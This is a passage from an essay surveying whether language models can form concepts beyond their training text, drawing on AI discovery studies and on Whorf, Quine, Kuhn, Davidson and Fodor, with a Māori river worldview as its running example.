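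Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the trend by training two open models, from OpenAI and Google, on materials in a public database. They varied the share of element combinations, such as iron with oxygen, that appeared only once in the training examples. The models received a set of elements, some target properties and a description of the crystal's structure, and had to give the exact formula. All the test formulas first appeared in the database after the training data ended. The models got more formulas right when a larger share of the combinations appeared only once in training. The same was true when they had to find a single change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a specified activity in three types of cell.

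Several checks support the result. The trend persisted when the number of different element combinations stayed fixed, so variety alone doesn't explain it. It disappeared when one of the models trained on the same examples three or five times, which made its confidence less accurate, as the theory predicts. Training on DNA alone did not help with materials.

Models can therefore produce correct statements that their training text did not contain. But a "discovery" here is a formula that people later recorded, written in ordinary chemical notation from elements that the prompt supplied. The theory likewise concerns which statements on a fixed list of possible statements are true. It doesn't cover statements that a new ontology might add to the list.

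The results also suggest a danger for thinly documented traditions. If most of the facts about a people appear only once in a model's training data, we would expect the model to produce many new statements about that people, some correct and some invented, and an outsider could rarely tell them apart.

### The novelty horizon

The most sweeping claim of a hard limit comes from Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They hold that a language model cannot reliably do a task if any of these is true:

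- the answer lies outside the "convex hull" of the training data;
- the task needs causal reasoning that the correlations in the text do not encode;
- the task concerns events, theories or data that first appeared after the text ends.

They add that neither larger models nor better prompts could overcome this.

If each training example is a point in space, the convex hull is the region inside a tight wrapping around all the points. Every point in that region is a weighted average of training examples, so the first condition relies on the assumption that a model can only blend its training examples.

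Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, undermine this assumption. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the hull, even when they come from the same source as the training data. A simple calculation shows why. Take 1,000 training examples in a space with 4,000 independent dimensions. On any one dimension, a new example has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being more extreme than all the others, which would put it outside the hull. The chance of avoiding this on all 4,000 is

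(1 − 2/1,001)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

More training examples make a new input more likely to fall inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If neural networks could not work outside this region, they would fail on almost all new high-dimensional inputs.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes part of this in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, finding that most new examples do fall inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. But an example's closeness to the training data was a better guide to whether the network got it right than whether it fell inside the hull. This supports a more modest view, in which models become less reliable as problems become less familiar, with no fixed point beyond which they fail.

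The second condition is close to a definition, since no system can use reasoning it has not learned. It doesn't help settle the actual dispute, which is over how much causal reasoning a model can learn from text. The third condition has counterexamples. Uzunoglu and colleagues' models identified materials that entered the database after the models' training text ended. Claude also could not have learned its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from existing text, since the problem was open until Levent Alpöge released that proof in November 2026.

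In an experiment, Kimuya and colleagues also asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program that would generate voltage and current readings for a short circuit with protective diodes, and compared the output with real measurements. When the model was given only the nominal voltages and currents, its program calculated one quantity from the other, so the readings fitted Ohm's law to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. The real readings were off by about 0.006 ohms, because real instruments make separate errors in measuring voltage and current. When the model was given the full procedure, its program generated only voltages below 0.3 volts, although all the real ones were higher, and made the current fall as the voltage rose.

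These failures are a good reason not to accept a model's invented data as measurements, but they are weak evidence of a horizon. The model also got the direction of the relationship wrong for Ohm's law at low voltages, which is supposed to be well inside the horizon. No person tried the same task, and a physicist who had to make up readings for a circuit without measuring it might also get the errors wrong. The researchers' own equation for the circuit predicted the real voltages slightly less well than guessing the average voltage. Scientists are also not supposed to invent measurements, so doing so is a strange test of discovery.

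### Does a new theory need a body?

Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump to new axioms is more careful and covers only the physical sciences. It starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference: deduction, which works out what follows from a rule; induction, which finds a rule that fits many cases; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation for something surprising. Zahavy accepts that models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but argues that neither could have produced general relativity.

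Induction would have failed because Newton's theory of gravity already fit almost all the data. Its one known failure was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have had little reason to replace the theory. Deduction would also have failed, because it needs axioms to start from. Einstein found his by imagining a fall from a roof and realising that a falling person would feel no gravity. Zahavy concludes that a language model could not have made this step because it has never felt anything fall, and proposes giving models a simulated physical world in which they can act.

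The point about data is strong, but prediction error is not the only possible signal. Zahavy notes that a conflict between two theories first troubled Einstein, and that a model could probably find such a conflict by searching the literature. The last step of the argument is the weakest, because Einstein's use of an imagined sensation shows one way to reach a new axiom but doesn't rule out others.

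Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, disputes this step, arguing that a good diagram or notation can expose a hidden structure and that recognising the structure doesn't require a body. The evidence is a single episode in which a model received a figure from work on the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematics at the centre of the figure was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from the distorted images of distant galaxies, and then checked the equivalence.

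If the episode happened as described, it refutes the claim that every scientific abduction requires a body. Farmer claims only this and proposes a benchmark to measure how often models can make such abductions. A defender of Zahavy could still reply that recognizing two existing structures as the same is different from proposing a new axiom. That reply has some force, though Einstein's own insight was partly a recognition that gravity and acceleration have the same effects.

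The argument about bodies may matter more for worldviews than for physics, because it isn't obvious that a simulated river would supply the relationships with the river that Rāwiri describes. But a model without those relationships might still reason correctly about what they require.

### Does an error have to hurt?

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that bodies are not the missing ingredient and suggest another. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light in packets of size

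E = hν

where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. In their account, Planck abandoned a classical assumption because this error was too costly to live with. They propose that a system can produce a new axiom only if its errors have a physical cost that rises with the size of the error. A language model with fixed weights uses the same energy to write a true sentence as a false one of the same length, so it has nothing to force it to revise a rule.

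The history fits the proposal poorly. In October 1900, Planck published a formula that matched the latest measurements, and he arrived at the energy packets later, while trying to derive it. Balani and Panda acknowledge that the formula fitted the data without any packets. It is also unclear whether Planck's brain used more energy with a wrong theory of radiation than it would have with a right one. The burdens they describe are years of failed work and, for Planck's contemporary Ludwig Boltzmann, professional isolation.

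Their mathematical argument also has a gap. They prove that a model's uncertainty about the next token depends only on its weights, its temperature setting and the text so far. They infer from this that the uncertainty can't depend on whether a problem is familiar. That doesn't follow, because the problem is part of the text. A model could be 99% sure of the next token on a familiar problem and 30% sure on an unfamiliar one.

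Balani and Panda cite experiments in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters got every question right when it had to recall established results, but only 17% right on problems unlike its training text. Its average uncertainty hardly changed, which is good evidence that the model did not detect when problems were beyond its ability. They say they have not tested whether facing consequences for errors would help a person or a model find new axioms.

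### New concepts from old parts, and from feedback

These arguments treat a new concept as something that cannot come from old ones. Mathematics suggests otherwise. Suppose a text discusses only ordinary numbers, none of which gives −1 when multiplied by itself. A reader could still define a new kind of number as a pair of ordinary ones, with the rule

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

Under this rule, (0, 1) × (0, 1) = (−1, 0), and (−1, 0) corresponds to −1. These pairs are the complex numbers, and their definition uses only arithmetic already in the text. The hard part is finding this rule among countless useless ones and recognizing that it is worth having.

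If many new concepts are like this, learning from a fixed body of text limits what a model is likely to find more than what it could represent, though that is still a serious limit. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of the first two, but put only a question mark for new frameworks. They attribute the wider trend towards prediction without explanation to what researchers have chosen to build, rather than to an inherent limit on AI.

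Another reply is that current models learn from more than a fixed body of text. Post-training rewards them for solving problems, and a program or a person judges the solutions. When a checker rejects a model's proof, the model receives information that it had not extracted from its training text. Laboratory experiments could give it facts that it could not work out from the text. A model that has to keep trying until its proof passes also uses more computing time when it makes more mistakes, which is at least close to the penalty that Balani and Panda ask for.

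AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is the clearest case of a model learning concepts from feedback. It was given the rules but no human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human experts lacked. They searched for directions in its internal state that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept only the directions that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

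Four grandmasters tried to solve chess puzzles that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage comes from only a dozen or so puzzles, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could be luck or practice. Some players may also know a concept but seldom use it, which would make it rare in human games. Still, these possibilities don't easily explain all the results, which are reasonable evidence that a machine can form useful concepts it did not get from people.

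AlphaZero shows that machines are not confined to human concepts, but it is not a language model. It moved beyond those concepts by playing games against an opponent, each with a clear result. A language model has no comparable test of whether it has understood a worldview. The nearest equivalent would be corrections from people who hold that worldview.

### Would different learners form the same concepts?

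If all capable learners end up with the same concepts, the choice of training text matters less than it seems. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that neural networks trained on different data, even pictures instead of text, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They reason that pictures and sentences are both produced by the same world, so a model that predicts either well enough must represent that world.

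Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models represent things similarly, using about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the best overlap was only about 0.16, or fewer than two of the ten. That is still well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 is a lot or a little.

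Today's models may also agree because their developers collect training data from much the same web. The hypothesis is most plausible for information that both kinds of data contain. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech. Similarly, two peoples may both write about a river's floods, while only one writes about people's obligations to the river.

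John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents states more exactly when two learners must share a concept. A latent is something that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two gauges on the same stretch of river, each with a long series of readings, and call the series X and Y. The water level, L, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

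- once L is known, X reveals nothing more about Y;
- X alone is enough to work out L, and so is Y alone.

Suppose another learner explains the same readings with a different latent variable, M, and that X and Y are also independent given M. Because L can be worked out from either series alone, L must be independent of itself given M. This is possible only if M determines L. Anyone who knows M can therefore work out the water level, whatever M is called and whatever else it includes.

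The proof requires both learners to make the same predictions about the readings. A hydrologist and a Whanganui elder who predict floods equally well would meet this condition, so each must have something from which the other could recover the water level. The proof does not guarantee this for *mouri*, unless it too could be worked out from separate parts of evidence that both accept. Models trained on different traditions' writings would also make different predictions about what people write next, so they would not meet the condition.

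Chess provides some evidence on each side. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts inside a program that had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may have moved away from human concepts, or they may hold them in a form that is harder to read.

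Chess also has the same rules for everyone, which should favour convergence. Social concepts have no such shared rules, and the little evidence available on them points to differences. For example, Grigorian and Yaghoobian's model, trained on nineteenth-century text, associates "progress" with different words than a model trained on modern text does.

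## Could a worldview be impossible to express in another's concepts?

Learners trained on different texts may form different concepts. Some linguists and philosophers go further and claim that two human communities' concepts can differ so much that neither community's language can express the other's beliefs. If English could not express the Whanganui account of the river, neither more English text nor a better prompt would help a model represent it.

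A framing could be unavailable to a model in three ways. The model might be unable to express it in any words. It might be unable to acquire the framing, because its way of learning can't produce the concepts. Or it might be able to do both but never use the framing unless asked. Most of the classic arguments are about people, and none of them supports all three conclusions.

### Languages that divide the world differently

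The best-known version of the claim comes from Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American linguist who studied Hopi, a language of Arizona. In *Science and Linguistics*, Whorf (1940) wrote, "We dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages." English has nouns for lightning, waves and flames, just as it does for houses. According to Whorf, such brief events can only be verbs in Hopi. He found no division between nouns and verbs in Nootka, a language of Vancouver Island, so its speakers refer to a house by saying something like "it houses".

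Whorf's boldest example was time. He wrote that a Hopi speaker says "I left on the fifth day" rather than "I stayed five days", and that Hopi verbs mark whether the speaker is reporting, expecting or generalising, rather than past, present and future. He thought a physics built on Hopi could do without time and speed. He concluded that people with the same evidence will arrive at the same picture of the universe only if their languages are similar or "can in some way be calibrated".

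Later research has weakened the Hopi example. In *Hopi Time* (1983), the linguist Ekkehart Malotki documented many Hopi expressions for time. Grammar is also weak evidence of belief, since English speakers say the sun rises without thinking it circles the Earth.

Tests of Whorf's idea have mostly used colour words. According to *Linguistic relativity*, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay found universal constraints on colour vocabulary in 1969, which many people thought refuted the idea for colour, though relativists dispute this. Researchers took up the question again in the late 1980s. In a 2007 experiment, Winawer and colleagues found that Russian speakers, who have separate everyday words for light and dark blue, told two blues apart faster when they had different names. English speakers showed no such advantage. This is a real effect of language, but a difference in reaction time is far from enough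 to show that speakers of different languages live in different worlds.

Whorf had another argument that doesn't depend on Hopi. He imagined people who can see only the colour blue. They would have no word for blue and could not state the rule that they see only blue, because nothing in their experience contrasts with it. They would first need to see some other colour. Whorf thought the grammar of our own language is invisible to us in the same way.

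### Rabbits, or stages of rabbits

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist trying to find out what a people's words mean without an interpreter, a dictionary or a related language. A speaker says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses "rabbit", then asks "Gavagai?" in many other situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. If the speaker agrees whenever a rabbit is in view and disagrees otherwise, the linguist can match the whole sentence "Gavagai" with "There's a rabbit".

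The words may still differ in what they refer to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in that rabbit's life. The speaker would agree to "gavagai" in exactly the same situations whether it meant "rabbit" or "rabbit stage". Pointing doesn't help either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it.

The linguist could point twice, a minute apart, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But the question uses the local expression for "same". A "yes" suggests that gavagais are whole rabbits if that expression means "is the same as", but it fits rabbit stages equally well if the expression means "is a stage of the same animal as". Quine argues that by adjusting enough of the dictionary at once, the linguist can make either translation fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them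 correct. Becoming bilingual doesn't settle which translation is correct, because two bilinguals could speak both languages identically and still translate differently from one to the other.

This means Quine offers Whorf only doubtful support. He thinks talk of deep differences in outlook begins to lose its meaning when the differences depend on the translator's choice of dictionary. But he allows that some differences don't depend on that choice. He cites a report of islanders who speak of pelicans as their half-brothers. They have a short sentence they would agree to on seeing either a half-brother or a pelican, and English has no such sentence. That difference shows in speakers' behaviour, whichever dictionary the translator uses. A language with one everyday word for both elders and rivers would differ from English in the same objective way.

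Quine also advises that the stranger the belief a translation attributes to people, the more we should suspect the translation. This is a sensible guard against making foreigners sound foolish, but a translator who follows it too readily will turn "the river is our ancestor" into a figure of speech, a reading that Rāwiri's account rules out. Quine does accept a startling translation, such as one that says all rabbits are reincarnated men, if avoiding it would make the dictionary far more complicated.

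### Theories without a common measure

Thomas Kuhn met the problem as a graduate student in the 1940s, when he found passages in Aristotle's physics that seemed to be nonsense (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*). They began to make sense once he noticed that the word translated as "motion" covered growth, decay and other kinds of change as well as movement from place to place.

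Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend called such pairs of theories "incommensurable", a term from geometry. The diagonal of a square with side 1 is √2, which is not a ratio of whole numbers, so no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Incommensurable theories similarly lack a shared language. Kuhn (1983) wrote in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that when the meanings of central terms change, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. For instance, "planet" includes the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the Earth but not the Sun in Copernicus's.

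In 1962 Kuhn said that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution work in different worlds. He later narrowed the claim to small groups of terms that depend on each other for their meaning. He also insisted that people can compare incommensurable theories and choose between them rationally.

Kuhn gives a later example in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, where he argues that before 1907 Max Planck used "energy element hν" for a division made in thought, like a mark on a ruler, and not for an indivisible unit of energy. If Kuhn is right, Balani and Panda read a later concept into Planck's words when they tell the familiar story that Planck proposed physical packets of energy in 1900. Someone who knew only the later meaning would find Planck's early papers confused and might blame him for the confusion.

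### Davidson's case against conceptual schemes

Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) is the most influential attack on these ideas. He observes that Whorf uses English to explain how Hopi differs from English, and that Kuhn is brilliant at describing old science in modern terms. Their success suggests that the differences were never as great as they claimed.

His argument starts by linking conceptual schemes to languages. People whose languages can be translated into each other share a conceptual scheme, so people have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails, either totally or partially.

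Suppose explorers meet creatures whose noises nobody can translate at all. To treat a noise as an assertion, the explorers have to suppose that the creature believes something and intends to express it. But they can't say in any detail what it believes without translating some of the noises. So whatever convinces them that nothing is translatable also removes their reason for thinking the creatures are speaking. Davidson admits this argument is too quick, because it comes close to making "translatable into our language" part of the definition of a language.

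He therefore looks for a way to recognise a language without relying on translation. Relativists usually say that a scheme either organises or fits reality or experience. But one can only organise something that has parts. A person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and nothing in it. If two languages organise the same items, they have a good deal in common, and translators can start there.

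"Fitting" does no better. A theory that fitted all possible evidence, past and future, would simply be true. A different scheme would then be a body of sentences that are mostly true but untranslatable. Davidson replies that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation, and relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski. On Tarski's account, a theory of truth for German, stated in English, has to imply sentences such as

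"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white

and the right-hand side translates the left. Without a translation there is nothing to write there.

This last step is the weakest. It may show that we could never recognise an untranslatable language, but not that none exists. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines a population whose mental age never exceeds nine. A philosopher among them could argue, as Davidson does, that no language expresses anything they cannot translate. The philosopher would be wrong, because our language can express general relativity, which nobody in that population could understand.

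Davidson's argument about partial failure of translation is harder to reject. Suppose a ketch sails by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the smaller mast.) Either the friend has mistaken one for the other, or they use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We know only which sentence the friend accepts, and that depends on both what they believe and what they mean. An interpreter has to start by assuming that speakers are right about most things, which philosophers call charity. The interpreter then attributes any remaining disagreement to belief or to meaning, whichever makes the whole account simplest. No evidence can settle whether a speaker has a different belief or a different concept.

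Translators face the same choice with the river. They usually translate the Māori word *tupuna* as "ancestor". A translator who does so will report a surprising belief, that a river is an ancestor. Another may decide that *tupuna* has a broader meaning than "ancestor", and report an unfamiliar concept and an unsurprising belief. Both translations can account for everything the speakers say. Davidson concludes that nobody can intelligibly say either that people's conceptual schemes differ or that everyone shares a single one.

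Davidson's point is about how to classify the difference, and it doesn't show that the difference is small. An elder who refuses to let a power company swap one river for another will refuse under either classification, and a model that accepts the swap has failed to reason as the elder would.

### Learning a language without translating it

The strongest reply is that understanding does not require translation. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) describes how Kuhn earlier pictured scientists on either side of a revolution recognising that they speak different languages and working to become translators. He later holds, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, that a speaker of one language can, with enough effort, understand anything said in another, but must learn that language to do so. Quine's linguist is really a language learner, and may become fluent but still find sentences that have no equivalent in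 their own language.

Kuhn's best illustration is how students learn Newton's physics. Before the course, most think a thrown ball needs a force to keep it moving and a spinning top does not. For Newton, forces act in both cases, and only steady motion in a straight line needs no force. No definition in the students' old vocabulary conveys this, so teachers use examples, such as a block of ice sliding across glass.

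A student learns the word "mass" together with the law that force equals mass times acceleration. If the same force makes one block speed up half as fast as another, the first block has twice the mass. The student therefore learns how to use "mass" from the same law that describes how blocks behave. Because "force", "mass" and "weight" depend on one another in this way, a student can't add them one at a time to Aristotle's vocabulary.

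Hilary Putnam called it incoherent to say that Galileo's notions were incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, defends Kuhn by distinguishing translation, which is a relation between languages, from understanding, which is a relation between a person and a language. Children learn to understand their first language without having another to translate it into, and a fluent bilingual doesn't need to convert either language into the other. Sankey adds that two theories can fail to translate into each other while both belong to a wider language, such as English, in which people can discuss them.

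This reply limits what untranslatability can mean, because English speakers who lack a word can borrow one, as they borrowed "taboo" from Polynesia. Sankey grants that natural languages have no fixed borders and that speakers could extend them without limit. Anything thinkable is then expressible in English, provided that "English" includes whatever its speakers may later add. An English text that uses *mouri* and teaches its use through many cases can express claims that older English could not. Untranslatability in Kuhn's sense therefore applies to a vocabulary at a particular time, and people can remove it by learning.

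Davidson's argument about total failure of translation doesn't apply to Kuhn's position, because the failures Kuhn describes are local and most of the vocabulary is shared. On partial failure, Kuhn can say that rejecting a sentence differs from having no way to state it. If "planet" means something that moves around a stationary Earth, "The Earth is a planet" is closer to nonsense than to an ordinary error. The line between nonsense and wild falsehood is blurred, as Davidson would insist. But Kuhn explains, as Davidson does not, why a historian who knows every fact about Aristotle's life can still misread him until they understand the old vocabulary.

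### Can anyone learn a concept they could not already express?

Kuhn takes it for granted that people can learn new concepts. Jerry Fodor denied it. Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), the transcript of a symposium, contains his own summary of the argument he had made famous thirty years earlier:

- To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and then confirm it.
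- Nobody can form the hypothesis without the concepts that it uses, so nobody can learn the most basic concepts this way.
- Most concepts are basic, in that they have no definition in simpler terms.

It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts. Most critics attacked the last premise, so Fodor offered a version of the argument that doesn't need it. Suppose "bachelor" does mean "unmarried man". To learn this, a child must consider the hypothesis that "bachelor" applies to unmarried men. A child who can think about being an unmarried man already has the concept, and only learns which word goes with it.

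Fodor claimed that evidence and reasoning cannot produce a concept, but he did not conclude that every concept is present at birth. A concept might appear through some process other than learning, as when a duckling fixes on the first moving thing it sees.

At the same symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler rejected the first premise. She argued that babies have no concepts in which to state a hypothesis, so they must begin by redescribing what they see in a few simple spatial terms. An early concept of an animal might be something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. Fodor could answer that these spatial terms must then be innate, which Mandler accepts. But her account requires only about sixteen of them, far fewer than one innate concept for every word.

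In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Susan Carey replies that children build some new concepts by "bootstrapping". Her main example is counting. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. The child hands over one toy when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for three or five. Months later the child learns what "two" means, and later still "three". Then the child notices that each next word in the list goes with a collection that has one more thing in it. From then on, "seven" has an exact meaning for the child, although nobody taught it separately. Carey argues that the memorized list, meaningless at first, helps the child build a concept that the child could not have stated before.

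Fodor's supporters are not persuaded. *fodor on concepts* (2013) calls it beyond dispute that induction needs a range of possible hypotheses, and concludes that nobody can enlarge that range by induction. If the child infers that the next word means one more, the child could already represent "one more". Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield made a related objection in 2006, that the toys a child has counted are consistent with ordinary numbers but also with a system that starts again after some large number. Noticing the parallel therefore can't by itself give the child the right concept. Laurence and Margolis, in *Radical Concept Nativism*, also find earlier replies to Fodor inadequate, mainly because they don't explain where new basic concepts come from.

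*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) extends the argument to neural networks. A network's design determines which weight settings are possible, and training only selects among them. In that sense, training doesn't expand what the network could represent, just as writing a program in Python doesn't expand what Python can compute.

They answer that expressive power in this sense is the wrong measure. People can probably already express, in principle, anything a computer could calculate, so there may be no expressive power left to gain. People are instead limited by time and memory.

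A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a learner has ten basic concepts and needs to find a specific string of twenty of them. There are 10²⁰ such strings, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Suppose the learner has also named four useful combinations of five concepts each, and the target consists of those four in some order. With fourteen names to choose from, there are only 14⁴, or 38,416, strings of four to try. The learner could already express the target using the ten basic concepts, but the four new names make it practical to find.

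This seems the right way to resolve the dispute. Fodor's conclusion may be true of what a learner could represent in principle, but "learning a concept" normally means becoming able to use it in thought, and people plainly do that. Complex numbers are new to a learner in this sense, even though they can be defined as pairs of real numbers.

Colin McGinn defends a different limit in a 1989 article on consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. A rat will never understand algebra, however well it is taught, and McGinn suspects that humans will likewise never understand the link between brain and mind. One objection is that humans, unlike rats, can at least state the question. McGinn can reply that being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand its answer.

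McGinn's idea doesn't support closure between human cultures, because a baby born anywhere could grow up in Whanganui and acquire the concepts people use there. A language model learns very differently from a baby, so this argument doesn't rule out closure for models.

### Anthropologists and the many worlds

Since the 1990s, a group of anthropologists has returned to speaking of different worlds, in what they call the ontological turn. They describe differences in what exists, whereas earlier anthropologists described different cultural views of a single nature.

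Eduardo Viveiros de Castro bases his version on Amazonian peoples who hold that jaguars see themselves as people and see manioc beer where humans see blood. On this account, humans and jaguars share a culture, in which everyone drinks beer, but live among different things. He warns translators against assuming that a shared word refers to the same thing for both sides.

In *The Body Multiple* (2002), Annemarie Mol argues that hardening of the arteries is several realities within one Dutch hospital. It is pain when walking for doctors in the consulting room and a thickened vessel wall for those using a microscope. The pain and the thickened wall don't always occur together, and the staff have to work to coordinate them. Marisol de la Cadena describes protests against a mine near Ausangate, a mountain in Peru, where some protesters feared that Ausangate would be angry and might kill. She argues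 that for them Ausangate is a mountain but not only a mountain, and that politicians who interpret this as a "cultural belief" have already decided that it is only a mountain.

Critics ask what "worlds" adds to "worldviews". At a debate in Manchester in 2008, anthropologists argued over the motion that ontology is just another word for culture. David Graeber objected in 2015 that if each people's statements define their own reality, nobody can be puzzled or mistaken about their own world. People he knew in Madagascar, he noted, were often unsure how their charms worked. Davidson's opening observation also applies, since these books explain the other worlds in academic prose. Mol's hospital example weakens the link between ontologies and peoples. If one building contains several realities, and people there move between them every day, then different realities are no obstacle to understanding.

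The ontological turn works better as advice about method. Its proponents ask translators to question their own terms before they question the speaker's beliefs. This usefully corrects Quine's preference for translations that attribute ordinary beliefs to the speaker.

Some Indigenous scholars also claim that parts of an ontology aren't statements. Vanessa Watts, who is Mohawk and Anishinaabe, uses the term "Place-Thought" (2013) for the understanding that land is alive and thinks, and that people's thinking comes from it. In her view, treating the story of Sky Woman's fall to Earth as a myth that illustrates a belief already separates thought from place. In a 2020 position paper on Indigenous protocol and AI, Jason Edward Lewis and colleagues similarly stress that Indigenous knowledge belongs to particular territories and to relationships with mutual obligations. They also deny that there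 is a single Indigenous perspective. Zoe Todd, a Métis anthropologist, has criticised the ontological turn for crediting European theorists with ideas that Indigenous thinkers already held.

On Watts's view, if the meaning of a word such as *mouri* depends partly on what people do at the river, then a reader who has only the sentences may not fully understand even those sentences. This is a stronger claim than that a description leaves out part of a practice, which one could also say of a swimming manual without concluding that swimming is inexpressible.

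### What these arguments would show about a language model

Kuhn's argument is the best case that a model cannot express a framing, but at most it shows that a model confined to ordinary English could not state some claims. A model can also use words from any language in its training text and new words from the prompt. It learns languages mostly as Kuhn says a historian must, from their use in many sentences rather than from a dictionary.

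However, Llama 2's middle layers seemed to lean towards English in tests by Wendler and colleagues. If a model treats *mouri* internally as a variant of "life force", it is like a translator who never became bilingual. That would be a fault in what the model had learned, which more text or better training might correct.

Quine's argument means that a tester could never prove from a model's answers alone which ontology the model uses, since another reading will always fit. It doesn't establish closure of any kind, and it gives no reason to hold models to a higher standard than people, because the same limit applies to a tester who questions an elder. Davidson's argument, if sound, rules out a worldview that is wholly inexpressible to outsiders, but it leaves open whether a particular model has learned enough to interpret a particular people.

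Fodor's argument about concept acquisition would show that training can never give a model a concept outside the range its design allows. For a large network that range is enormous, and nobody has given a reason to think it includes "mortgage" but excludes *mouri*. The argument therefore does not show that models are unable to learn unfamiliar worldviews in particular. McGinn's idea could show this, but only if someone identified a feature of how models learn that blocks certain concepts.

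The most plausible obstacle is a lack of practice. Kuhn says that describing an example to a student usually works as well as showing it, but his students already have a vocabulary for physical objects, much of which they learned by handling things. A model trained only on text learns only from descriptions. Experiments are needed to determine whether this leaves a gap in its reasoning, and the success of models in physics and mathematics suggests that descriptions can teach a model a lot. But text can't supply the relationships with the river that Rāwiri describes, and if these are part of the worldview, a model could at most acquire the rest.

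Whorf's people who see only blue illustrate the remaining possibility, that a model never uses a framing it could use. This is the most modest of the three claims and has the best evidence. For example, Haghighi and colleagues got trees without roots from GPT-4o, which could draw roots but didn't by default.

The comparison fits users better than models. A model's training text already includes other "colours", but a user who has seen only the default answer may have nothing to contrast it with.
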